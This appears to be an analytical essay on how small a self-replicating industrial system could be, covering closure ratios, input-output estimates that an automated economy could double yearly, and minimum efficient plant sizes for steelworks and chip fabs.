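Nearly all these designs need imports at some stage. Freitas and Gilbreath cite several studies that found that factories in space could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, although those factories were not designed to copy themselves. The rest consists of light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which space engineers call "vitamin parts".

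A system with closure *c* by mass must import (1 − *c*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) to grow from *M*₀ to *M*₁. A core with 96 per cent closure that grows from 100 to 100,000 tonnes must import 4 per cent of 99,900 tonnes, or about 4,000 tonnes. The table gives the imports needed at other levels of closure. Its last column assumes that machines last ten years on average, so a core of 100,000 tonnes replaces 10,000 tonnes a year even after it stops growing.

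| Closure by mass | Imports to grow from 100 to 100,000 tonnes | Imports during the last doubling | Yearly imports for replacement at 100,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,990 t | 5,000 t | 1,000 t |
| 96% | 3,996 t | 2,000 t | 400 t |
| 99% | 999 t | 500 t | 100 t |
| 99.9% | 100 t | 50 t | 10 t |

If the core doubles every year, its suppliers have to double their deliveries every year too, from 4 tonnes in the first year to about 2,000 in the tenth. Half of the imports therefore arrive during the last doubling. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a lunar plant with the same pattern. It would copy itself in 90 days using about four tons of special parts from Earth, so seven doublings, from one plant to 128, would take 21 months and about 500 tons of imports.

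The imported share is small by weight because it contains the products that are hardest to make. The National Space Society hosts a design for a space factory that imports about 4,900 tons from Earth for every 100,000 tons it produces. Of those imports, 4,200 tons are parts for klystrons (high-power microwave tubes) and voltage converters. The aluminium, silicon and glass come from the Moon.

Closure is much lower by value than by mass. Suppose, with invented prices, that the core's own machinery is worth $10 a kilogram and its imports cost $250 a kilogram. Each tonne added to the core then contains 960 kilograms that it made itself, worth $9,600, and 40 kilograms of imports costing $10,000. The core therefore has 96 per cent closure by mass but only 49 per cent by value. To pay for the imports, it must sell a tonne of machinery for every tonne it adds to itself, which roughly halves its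 growth. Proposals for small cores usually give closure by mass, but closure by value is a better guide to how fast a core that trades can grow.

### Metal parts are not enough

A commenter who had worked in automated machining told Feynman that being able to make almost any metal part would be valuable but would not make the core self-sufficient. The core would also need a steelworks, furnace linings, corrosion-resistant coatings, and chemical plants for plastics and lubricants. A milling machine cannot easily make the hard die that wire is drawn through, so the core would need to cut metal with electric sparks or electrochemically. Circuit boards and chips would each need their own set of plants.

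Some redesigns would shorten this list. The same commenter suggested driving most machine tools and robots by oil pressure from one large shared pump, which would replace many motors and their power electronics. Bearings that float on pressurised oil could replace ball bearings, which need hardened balls and races. These machines would waste more energy, but the core could make more of their parts itself.

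Estimates of the design work vary widely. The commenter thought that excellent engineers could automate the making of metal parts with 100 to 1,000 years of work, with much more needed for the rest. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) suggests that the equipment for shaping and assembling parts alone might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. A million AI engineers could do 200,000 years of work in about ten weeks, but Shubov's figure includes experiments, which take time however many engineers there are.

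Defenders of a small core can reasonably argue that, on Earth, it need not make everything it needs at first, because it can buy the rest. Four thousand tonnes is a small cargo, and at the invented price above it would cost $1 billion over ten years. But the core needs something to sell, and Feynman admitted that the market for small custom parts is limited, so it would soon have to make other goods. It would also depend on chip plants that people run. Shubov accepts this kind of dependence. His "guided" factory would import its most complicated machinery, and its human crew would grow as the factory did.

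Stockpiling avoids the dependence for a while. A core could buy its 4,000 tonnes in advance and grow to 100,000 tonnes. After that it would need another 400 tonnes a year for replacement, and more if it kept growing. Adding ten years of replacements would double the stockpile to 8,000 tonnes. Ten years might be long enough to build a chip plant, but without one the core would run down once the stockpile was gone, however fast it had grown. The argument for a small core therefore supports growth with trade much more strongly than survival without people.

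### What people have built

Nobody has built the 100-tonne seed, the six lunar generations or Feynman's box. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a lunar machine that would 3D-print its major components from local materials, but nobody has built that either. Shubov wrote in 2021 that no self-replicating factory existed, and thought one might come only after people had settled the solar system.

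Some of the technology already exists. Freitas and Zachary note that researchers in the 1950s built simple mechanical devices that could copy themselves in very specialised surroundings. Metzger and collaborators field-tested lunar excavators and ran plants that extract oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010.

The NASA team proposed four tests of increasing difficulty. First, a robot would assemble a working copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Second, the robot would also assemble other useful products. Third, it would make all the parts itself from metal bars and sheets, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In the last test, which no factory has yet passed, it would start from ore and soil.

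## The case that an automated economy could double every year

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with the whole of US industry, whereas designers of small industrial cores build up from a few machines. He calculates how fast US industry could grow if robots and AI did the work and all its output went into building more of it. Assuming production methods stay as they were in 2017, he estimates that it could double every year.

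### An economy with one product

Imagine an economy that makes a single product and uses it both as material and as machinery. Each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of material and takes *k* dollars of machinery, which wears out at a rate of *d* a year. If the economy reinvests everything, its growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.05. Machinery worth $80 then makes $100 of output a year. Materials take $50 of this and replacing worn machinery takes $4, which leaves $46 for new machinery. The growth rate is 46/80, or 0.575 a year. New machinery starts producing at once, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by 0.575, or 1.2 years.

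This is the economy's *maximum growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if nobody consumes any of its output. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many products. The formula does not include labour, which limits growth in today's economy because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as Binder explains, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out capital.

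The result depends heavily on *k*. If the same machines ran for twice as many hours and wore out no faster, *k* would fall to 0.4 and the growth rate would rise to 1.2, so the economy would double about every seven months.

### From one product to 398 industries

When an economy makes more than one product, its growth also depends on the mix of products. Suppose, with invented figures, that steelworks need $2 of machinery for each dollar of steel they make in a year, and machine-builders need $1 of machinery and 50 cents of steel for each dollar of machines. All machinery wears out at 10 per cent a year. If the economy has $40 million of machinery and splits it evenly, the steelworks make $10 million of steel, exactly what the machine-builders need to make $20 million of machines. Of those machines, $4 million replace worn-out machinery, and the other $16 million enlarge the stock by 40 per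 cent.

If $30 million of the machinery were in steelworks instead, the steelworks would make $15 million of steel. The machine-builders could then make only $10 million of machines, leaving two-thirds of the steel unused. Growth would drop to 15 per cent, even though the economy had the same amount of machinery.

Binder looks for the best mix of 398 industries. He writes the yearly outputs as a list *x* and solves

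*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *A* is a table of the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, *D* is a table of the worn-out capital it has to replace, and *B* is a table of the capital it needs. The equation requires each industry to make just enough to cover what all the others use up, wear out and add. Most mixes of output cannot satisfy all 398 lines at once, because some industries would have to grow faster than others. This is an eigenvalue problem, and its solution is a mix that keeps its proportions as it grows (the eigenvector) and that mix's growth rate *g* (the eigenvalue). The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees one such mix with positive output in every industry, and its *g* is the maximum growth rate.

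In the best mix of industries, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. This shift would take several years.

The tables *A*, *B* and *D* come from US government statistics for 2017. Input–output tables list the materials each industry uses, and companion tables list its equipment and buildings. Equipment typically wears out at 10 to 20 per cent a year and buildings at 2 to 4 per cent. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power companies, which industry uses but does not own, raising total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

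Tables like these have a good record over short periods. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed them, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's use of them is more demanding because he applies 2017 ratios to an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share.

### Growth rates with robots in place of workers

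Binder first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of the robots and computers that replace each industry's workers. He does this for four levels of plant use, based on a government survey of how intensively factories run.

| How plants run | Growth rate, free labour | Growth rate, priced labour | Doubling time, priced labour | Doubling time if replacing labour costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
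| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could service machines faster than human crews but tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool.

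The price of labour is based on a robot body that costs $30,000. Working around the clock, the robot does 8,760 hours of work a year, worth about $263,000 at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots made in small numbers cost far more, often over $100,000, but Binder argues that they use much the same parts as cars and could become as cheap to make. The payback time doesn't show how fast robots could multiply, because it measures profit at today's wages, and doubling the number of robots also takes more robot plants, steel and electricity. The doubling times in the table include all of these.

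A robot works four times as many hours as a person, so it replaces about four workers, and the robot bodies cost about $7,500 per manual worker replaced. The computing costs less, at about $3,300 per worker, because Binder assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre, including an eight-chip server, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. On these figures, making robots would account for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

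In his August 2026 article, Binder wrote that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. His May 2026 figures show a larger effect, with the doubling time at present running hours rising from 1.2 to 2.1 years. An economy that doubled every two years would still be growing very fast.

The computing figure could also be wrong by more than a factor of ten. It comes from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. If each worker took 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, replacing one would cost about $330,000, three times the figure in his tenfold case. In replies to comments, Binder accepted that growth could slow substantially if computing were a thousand times as expensive, but he expected costs to fall too quickly for the slowdown to last.

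### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would force miners into poorer and deeper deposits, where each tonne of metal takes more equipment. Binder models this by raising the capital that mining needs per dollar of output. With plants running around the clock, doubling this capital requirement for all mining, including oil and gas, lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.70. Raising it tenfold lowers the growth rate to 0.32.

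Most of that drop comes from oil and gas. Metals matter much less because mining them takes only a small part of the economy's capital and iron, the metal a fast-growing economy needs most, is abundant. Binder estimates that realistic increases for all metals together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Copper is the most troublesome of the bulk metals. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. In an economy ten times the present size, Binder expects it to fall to about 0.15 per cent and mining to need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. Near 0.1 per cent, copper stops forming separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. To carry the same current, an aluminium conductor needs about 1.6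 times the cross-section but weighs half as much.

Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and producers could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. By Binder's rough estimate, doubling the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and enlarging it fivefold would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion. At one doubling a year, a fivefold expansion would take two years and four months. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal could last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

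An economy could run on electricity from other sources, but those take more capital. At the costs expected for 2030, an economy run on nuclear power would have a growth rate of 0.50 and double in 1.4 years. One run on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would have a growth rate of 0.45 and double in 1.5 years, or 1.9 years at 2023 costs. Four hours of storage does not last a night, so an economy that relied on solar power alone would have to build more batteries or stop its factories until morning, and either would slow its growth further.

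Binder estimates depletion only for economies up to ten times the present size, which yearly doubling would reach in a little over three years. He argues that technology would have changed completely by then. His figures for metals and energy therefore support a few years of very fast growth, and further growth depends on new methods or substitutes.

With mining and fuel costs twice as high and an allowance for construction lags, Binder gets doubling times of 1.2 years for plants that run around the clock with normal stoppages and nine months for plants that never stop. Both figures assume that nobody consumes anything. If people consumed half the output, the economy would take 20 months to double. Binder thinks rivalry would keep consumption below half. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested only half, the first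 would be about twice as large as the second after two years.

### Other countries and other methods

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39, which would double the economy in 1.8 years. France's rate of 0.68 would double it in one year. Britain and Ireland have even higher rates, but he excludes them because Britain's capital data are faulty and multinational companies book profits in Ireland. The remaining 16 countries average 0.54, the same as the US figure from these tables. The yearly doubling is therefore not peculiar to American statistics, though all these countries use similar technology and buy machinery from one another.

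In the third part of the series, Binder considers only methods that exist or once existed, but lets industries choose the ones that suit cheap labour and fast growth. His central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. That step alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year when construction lags are included.

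Better management adds less. The best tenth of plants in a typical industry get at least 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant does, but Binder credits AI with closing only about a third of the gap. Cheaper and less durable equipment could help more. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its life. A cheap machine that lasts a few years would be better. Robots and computing would also cost only about 8 per cent of the wages they replace, so it would be worth using more of this automated labour and less machinery. The four changes together give a rate of 1.28, or a doubling in six and a half months.

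Old production methods already use more labour and less machinery. A steel mill in 1947, for example, used many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per ton, so it is the better choice once labour is nearly free. Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare across the decades, and used the model to choose the best method for each from those in use in five different years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with the savings on offices, management and durability, choosing methods this way raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

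Several of these steps rest on guesses. The limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. Binder also takes economists' findings on how firms respond to small changes in wages and applies them to a fall of more than 90 per cent. He cautions readers about both, and he has not recalculated ore depletion for the new mix of methods. The saving on offices and cabs is much more certain, and it alone brings the doubling time to nine and a half months.

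### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar place the yearly doubling in a sequence of three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. Robots would then take over physical work in factories that build more robots. Finally, very small machines would build almost anything and would copy themselves much faster because of their size.

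They estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over. Workers would become twice as productive, better management would triple firms' output, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. This looks too high. The threefold gain assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the top ones, while Binder's adjustment for the same effect is only about 10 per cent. The estimate also leaves out the extra materials and machines that more and better workers would need.

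For the robot stage, they reach a doubling time of about a year in two ways. One starts from US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. Working day and night under better management would shorten this to a year or less. This method is close to the one-product formula, and Binder was one of the people who suggested it to them, so it does not independently confirm his result. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturing relies on, which Binder's tables include.

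Their other calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads that cost over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would have to build factories at the same pace, and the factory cost in each robot would be ten times as high. Allowing for this and for the expense of building quickly raises the estimate to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about a year by assuming that human mental work makes up half of a robot's current cost.

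Forethought expects growth to speed up as robot-makers gain experience. Evidence from other industries suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If that takes three doublings, and the number of robots starts out doubling once a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would then take five and a quarter years instead of nine. However, Forethought has no trustworthy figures for robots, and depletion would tend to slow growth.

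In the last stage, the automated economy would double in days or weeks. The evidence is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that physics allows something with a brain to multiply that fast, but rats get their materials from food and do not have to smelt metal. The case for a yearly doubling does not depend on this stage.

### What the calculation leaves out

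Binder considers his yearly figure conservative about production methods, because it assumes those of 2017 factories, which were built around human workers and human wages. He also ignores the savings from producing at greater volume, and assumes that humanoid robots do the physical work, although special-purpose machines would often do it better. The official statistics count some obsolescence as wear, but equipment would not become obsolete if technology stood still.

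Other omissions make the figure too high. The basic rate excludes depletion, which he adds separately. He also assumes that a machine lasts as long running all week as it does running one shift. If wear rose in proportion to use, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower for plants running around the clock and 0.09 lower for plants that never stopped. Neither correction would change the conclusion.

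The assumption of full automation from the start matters far more. Binder assumes that the research needed for capable AI and robot workers is finished, and even his model of the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with mature automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study an economy that automates its tasks gradually. The tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others, so AI raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. Their model is based on the historical pace, at which firms automated about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, but AI may well automate tasks faster.

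The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

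### An economy a thousandth the size

If every industry in Binder's equation shrinks to a thousandth of its size, the growth rate *g* stays the same, because it depends only on ratios. The equation assumes *constant returns to scale*, meaning that half the plant makes half the output from half the materials. Binder therefore applies his growth rate to any economy that uses these methods, including one built from scratch. On paper, the $34 trillion of capital in his data could shrink to $34 billion, or even to $34,000, and still double every year, although the smallest version would include only a tiny fraction of a blast furnace.

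The equation doesn't include a minimum plant size. To add one to the invented economy of steelworks and machine-builders, suppose a steelworks needs at least $20 million of machinery. An economy too small to use a whole steelworks would then have to leave part of it idle.

| Total machinery | In steelworks | In machine-building | Machines made per year | Lost to wear per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
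| $60m | $30m | $30m | $30m | $6m | 40% |
| $40m | $20m | $20m | $20m | $4m | 40% |
| $30m | $20m | $10m | $10m | $3m | 23% |
| $24m | $20m | $4m | $4m | $2.4m | 7% |
| $22m | $20m | $2m | $2m | $2.2m | −1% |

Below about $22 million, this economy cannot replace its own machinery and shrinks. By $40 million, it is already growing at its full rate. Binder's method gives the 40 per cent correctly but cannot be used to find the $22 million minimum. If the economy had hundreds of indispensable plants, each reaching full use at a different economy size, growth would probably rise more gradually to the full rate.

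The figures for other countries do not show whether returns to scale are constant, even though some of the countries are small. New Zealand's rate is 0.64, well above Germany's, but New Zealand imports its cars and most of its heavy machinery and chips. Binder treats each country as if it did not trade, so the calculation in effect assumes that New Zealand could make the missing machines with the methods of the few related plants it has.

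Binder lists the savings from greater volume among the reasons an expanding economy might grow faster than he estimates. An economy much smaller than the US economy would lose those savings and grow more slowly than he estimates.

This matters most for chip-making. When asked whether chips would slow growth, Binder replied that they make up too little of the economy's capital to do so, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He added that he might have missed a bottleneck inside a broader sector. His capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so he assigns chip plants the average capital intensity of electronics manufacturing. His reply also concerns chips' share of capital in a very large economy, whereas a single chip plant could take up most of the capital in a small one.

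## How small each indispensable plant can be

A chip plant is a heavy burden on a small economy because nobody can build one at a hundredth of the size, although Binder's model in effect allows it. People who expect the minimum to be the size of a country think many plants cannot shrink far, while those who favour a small core think most can if the owner accepts higher costs. Economists and engineers have measured plant sizes for decades, but mostly to find the cheapest size rather than the smallest possible one.

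### From the size of a plant to the size of a system

Suppose that the smallest workable plant in industry *i* makes *m*ᵢ dollars of output a year, and that a system uses *s*ᵢ dollars of that product for each dollar of its total output *Y*. The system then uses *s*ᵢ*Y* dollars of the product a year, which keeps the plant busy only if

*Y* ≥ *m*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ

Each industry that the system needs sets a minimum for the system's total output, and the system must meet the largest of these minimums. For example, if the smallest workable chip plant makes $10 billion of chips a year, and chips are 2 per cent of the system's output, the system must produce at least $500 billion a year. If the smallest workable bearing plant makes $50 million of bearings a year, and bearings are 0.1 per cent of output, bearings require a total output of only $50 billion. A system that needs both must produce at least $500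 billion a year, and building smaller bearing plants would not lower that minimum.

A system can be smaller if a plant's product makes up more of its output, so what the system makes matters as much as the size of its plants. If chips were 10 per cent of output, the same chip plant would fit a system of $100 billion. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, primary metals have about eleven times their present share of output, so a steelworks would fit an economy about one-eleventh the size it needs today.

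The test assumes that the plant runs at full output, but a system can also leave a plant idle most of the time. A plant becomes a burden when the system is smaller than *m*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ, though the system may survive at a much smaller size.

### Why large plants are cheaper per unit

Under the six-tenths rule, equipment cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, so a plant with a tenth of the capacity costs about a quarter as much. Measured fabrication costs fit an exponent of two-thirds, according to Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins*. With the 0.6 exponent, a $100 million plant that makes 100,000 tons a year would shrink to a $25 million plant that makes 10,000 tons, and the equipment for each ton of yearly capacity would cost $2,500 instead of $1,000. At a thousandth of the original capacity, the equipment for each ton would cost about 16 times as much as in the original plant. This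 cost per ton rises smoothly as plants shrink, so the rule alone sets no minimum size. The rule applies to equipment but not to materials.

Smaller plants also need proportionally more spare equipment. A blast furnace, which smelts iron ore with coke, needs a new brick lining every three or four years, and the job takes two months. Tarr (1977), in *The Minimum Optimal Scale Steel Plant in the Mid-1970's*, concludes that an efficient steelworks needs at least two furnaces, because a works with only one would have no iron during relining. Similarly, a plant with one compressor needs a complete spare, which doubles the cost of its compressors, while a plant with 20 might need only two spares, which add 10 per cent.

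Large plants also spread the cost of design over more units. Reyes, in *A Cutting-Edge Chip Fab Costs $28 Billion*, estimates that a start-up spends about $1 million on salaries and waiting time to try five chip designs at an ordinary chip plant. That is $1,000 per chip if it sells a thousand chips, and ten cents per chip if it sells ten million.

### How economists measured efficient plants

Around 1951, Joe Bain asked managers in 20 US industries how large an efficient plant had to be. In most, one such plant had less than 2.5 per cent of national capacity. The figure was well under 1 per cent for meat packing and flour milling, but 10 to 30 per cent for typewriters. Later studies by Pratten in Britain and by Scherer and colleagues in six countries relied on engineering estimates of what plants of different sizes would cost to build and run. George Stigler's *survivor technique* instead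 looks at which plant sizes are common or becoming more common, on the theory that competition removes the inefficient ones.

Engineering and survivor estimates of efficient plant size can differ greatly. Lecraw (1978), in *Economies of Scale in Canadian Manufacturing*, reproduces estimates of the size of an efficient steelworks as a share of Canada's steel industry in 1967. The engineering estimate is 38.5 per cent and the survivor estimate is 0.2 per cent. For refrigerators and freezers, the figures are 143 per cent and 3.7 per cent. Canada had 33 refrigerator plants at the time, although by the engineering estimate its market was too small for even one efficient plant. Lecraw explains that tariffs protected them from cheaper imports.

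The survivor figures are therefore a poor guide to efficiency, but they are useful for judging self-sufficiency. A system that cannot trade also faces no competition from imports, and the Canadian plants show that factories far below the efficient size can make a product when nothing cheaper competes with them.

Estimates also depend on how the analyst defines the efficient size. Tarr defines it as the point where doubling output would cut unit cost by less than 2 per cent, while another author he cites uses 5 per cent. Tarr puts an efficient works with blast furnaces at 6 million tons of steel a year. Others had said 8.5 to 9 million, because they assumed that giant furnaces were cheaper. Cost figures that Tarr reproduces suggest that these differences in size have little effect on unit cost. Doubling a works from 5 to 10 million tons reduces the cost per ton by 3 per cent at most, and a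 works of 1 million tons has a cost per ton only about a tenth higher than one of 5 million.

A steelworks making six million tons a year would have produced 4 per cent of US steel output in 1973. The US economy was then worth roughly $8 trillion in today's money, so an economy of about $320 billion that used steel at the same rate could have supported one such works. According to Peltzman (1977), Bain and Stigler had both put the share needed for an efficient steel firm lower, at about 2 per cent of national steel output.

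The same calculation can be done for other industries with Lecraw's figures, which compare the engineering estimates with Canadian consumption around 1968. Canada's economy was then worth very roughly $500 billion in today's US dollars. Dividing that $500 billion by the number of efficient plants the Canadian market could hold gives the size of economy that would keep one plant busy.

| Industry | Efficient plants Canada could hold | Economy that keeps one busy | Rise in unit cost at one-third of efficient size |
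|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators and freezers | 0.7 | $710 billion | 6.5% |
| Steel from blast furnaces | 2.6 | $190 billion | 11% |
| Sulphuric acid | 2.7 | $185 billion | 1.5% |
| Car batteries | 4.6 | $110 billion | 4.6% |
| Bearings | 5.9 | $85 billion | 8% |
| Oil refining | 6.0 | $83 billion | 4.8% |
| Cement | 6.6 | $76 billion | 26% |
| Glass bottles | 7.2 | $69 billion | 11% |
| Bricks | 32 | $16 billion | 37.5% |

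Refrigerators have the highest figure, but a system without people could do without them. Steel has the highest figure among the products that an industrial system clearly needs. Its figure is lower than the $320 billion above mainly because most studies from the 1960s put the size of an efficient steelworks at 4 million tons instead of 6 million.

The last column matters more for a small system than the sizes do. A bearing plant at a third of the efficient size would fit an economy of $28 billion, and its bearings would cost 8 per cent more. If each further two-thirds cut in size added another 8 per cent, a plant at 1/27 of the efficient size would fit an economy of about $3 billion, and its bearings would cost 26 per cent more. Costs probably rise faster than this at small sizes, but they would have to rise much faster before bearings became unaffordable.

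The six-tenths rule gives cost penalties for smaller plants that are about the same as the measured ones. At a third of the capacity, equipment costs 55 per cent more per unit. If equipment makes up a fifth of total cost, the total rises by 11 per cent, which is the measured figure for steel and glass bottles.

These figures are old, and Lecraw notes that the efficient size was already rising in many industries. The engineering estimates also leave out transport. Canada's four largest cement firms ran 16 plants, although the whole market could support fewer than seven efficient ones, because cement is expensive to haul across a wide country. Lecraw considers it probably misguided to base policy on counts of efficient plants. *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (Pollock, 2005) summarises a later review by Scherer and Ross, which found that efficiency is similar over a wide range of firm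 sizes. For ordinary industrial goods, an economy of a few hundred billion dollars is enough to use efficient plants fully, and a much smaller one could produce them with inefficient plants.

### Chip plants in 2026

Leading-edge chips require a far larger plant. A production unit for 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced that the contract chipmaker TSMC makes in volume, costs $25 billion to $35 billion and begins processing about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. TSMC has applied for tax relief on a somewhat cheaper plant in Texas. Its buildings would cost $8.6 billion and its equipment $14.0 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, suggests that a new leading-edge plant may cost $55 billion or more.

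Reyes puts TSMC's price for a 2-nanometre wafer at $30,000. At that price, a plant that starts 240,000 wafers a year produces $7.2 billion of wafers annually. The share of chips in the economy is less certain. Lecture slides from Aalto University put world chip sales in 2022 at $574 billion, about 0.57 per cent of a world economy of some $100 trillion. A system that spent the same share on chips, and bought them all from this plant, would need an output of about $1.25 trillion, close to that of the Netherlands, to buy all the plant's wafers.

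That assumes it uses leading-edge chips for everything. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC boosts Arizona fab investment by $100B after strong second quarter* (2026) gives TSMC's sales for one quarter as $39.45 billion. At that rate, the world spends about 0.13 per cent of its output at TSMC, and an economy that spent the same share would need an output of about $5.5 trillion to fill one unit. An economy run by AI would buy more. If it spent 5 per cent of its output on such chips, an output of $144 billion would be enough. The estimate varies by a factor of almost 40 and the plant is the same in every case, so most of the uncertainty comes from how much computing the system needs.

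A workable plant can be smaller than 20,000 wafers a month, the minimum size used in all these figures. TSMC builds units of that size because they are profitable. A chip passes through many kinds of machine, some much faster than others, and a large plant has several of the slow ones to keep the fast ones constantly busy. The smallest workable plant would have one machine for each step. It would cost less in total but more per wafer, because most of its machines would often be idle.

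Factories that make chip-making equipment may set a higher minimum scale than chip plants do. In an invented example, a chip plant with $3 billion of lithography machines that replaces them every ten years buys $300 million of them a year. If the smallest workable lithography factory makes $3 billion of machines a year, it needs ten such plants as customers, which raises the minimum from $1.25 trillion to $12.5 trillion. Growth would help, because a system that doubled every year would also buy machines for new plants. The lithography factory itself depends on many specialised suppliers, each with its own smallest workable size.

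### Older chips and smaller steelworks

A system can lower the minimum by accepting older technology. A TSMC joint venture is building a plant in Dresden to make 28/22 and 16/12-nanometre chips for cars and industrial equipment. It should produce 480,000 wafers a year by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure*. GTAI's *TSMC Breaks Ground, Secures Subsidy for German Plant* (2024) puts its cost at €10 billion. Aalto University estimates that the world uses about 140 million wafers a year, so the Dresden plant could supply about 1/290 of the world's demand by area, enough for an economy of $345 billion.

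Older chips do less computing for the same money and electricity. If a system needed ten times as many to do the same work, it would spend a larger share of its output on chips, so it could use the Dresden plant's full capacity at about $34 billion. The system would grow more slowly, but the slowdown would be smaller than in Binder's case where replacing labour costs ten times as much, because that case also makes robot bodies ten times as expensive.

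Much smaller chip plants exist. Japan's national research institute AIST developed the "minimal fab", which needs no cleanroom because it processes half-inch wafers in sealed tools. Each tool is about 30 centimetres wide and 1.4 metres high, and the goal was to cut investment to a thousandth of a conventional plant's (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*, 2016). By 2020 the price of a minimal fab started at $5.8 million (SemiMedia, *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production*, 2020). If such a plant made chips worth its own price each year, an economy of $1 billion could use its full output.

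The chips made in a minimal fab are simple. The Japanese space agency JAXA (2019) reported that circuits made in one worked normally, including a shift register, which passes bits along a chain. Motor controllers and sensors might need little more. But the largest AI processors, at about 8 square centimetres, would not fit on a half-inch wafer, which has an area of about 1.2 square centimetres. A small system could make its control chips this way but would still need a large plant, or a supplier, for the chips that run its AI.

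Plants of intermediate size have a longer history. Semiconductor Digest's *Minifab key to low-cost chip production* describes a Japanese plan for a plant that would be profitable at $83 million when a conventional one cost $830 million. More recently, the start-up Fab2 set out to mass-produce small chip plants. It makes all its own tools, including pumps, valves and lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. If this works, it would shorten the chain of toolmakers as well as shrink the plant. Existing small chipmakers are weaker evidence that plants can be small. Japan has 73 companies with chip plants, and the 68 smaller ones hold 42 per cent of national capacity, according to OECD figures. They average about 30,000 wafers a month each, at least as many as TSMC's 2-nanometre unit.

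Steelmaking is easier to scale down. Mini-mills use electric furnaces to melt scrap, or iron made from ore without a blast furnace. Tarr puts their efficient size at 0.5 to 3 million tons a year, depending on the product. At the 1973 rate of steel use, a mill at the low end would have suited an economy of about $27 billion. A mill that makes only bars can be as small as 100,000 tons a year, which would suit an economy of about $5 billion. The thin sheet in motor cores needs a flat-rolling mill, but a mill can make narrow strip at half a million tons a year.

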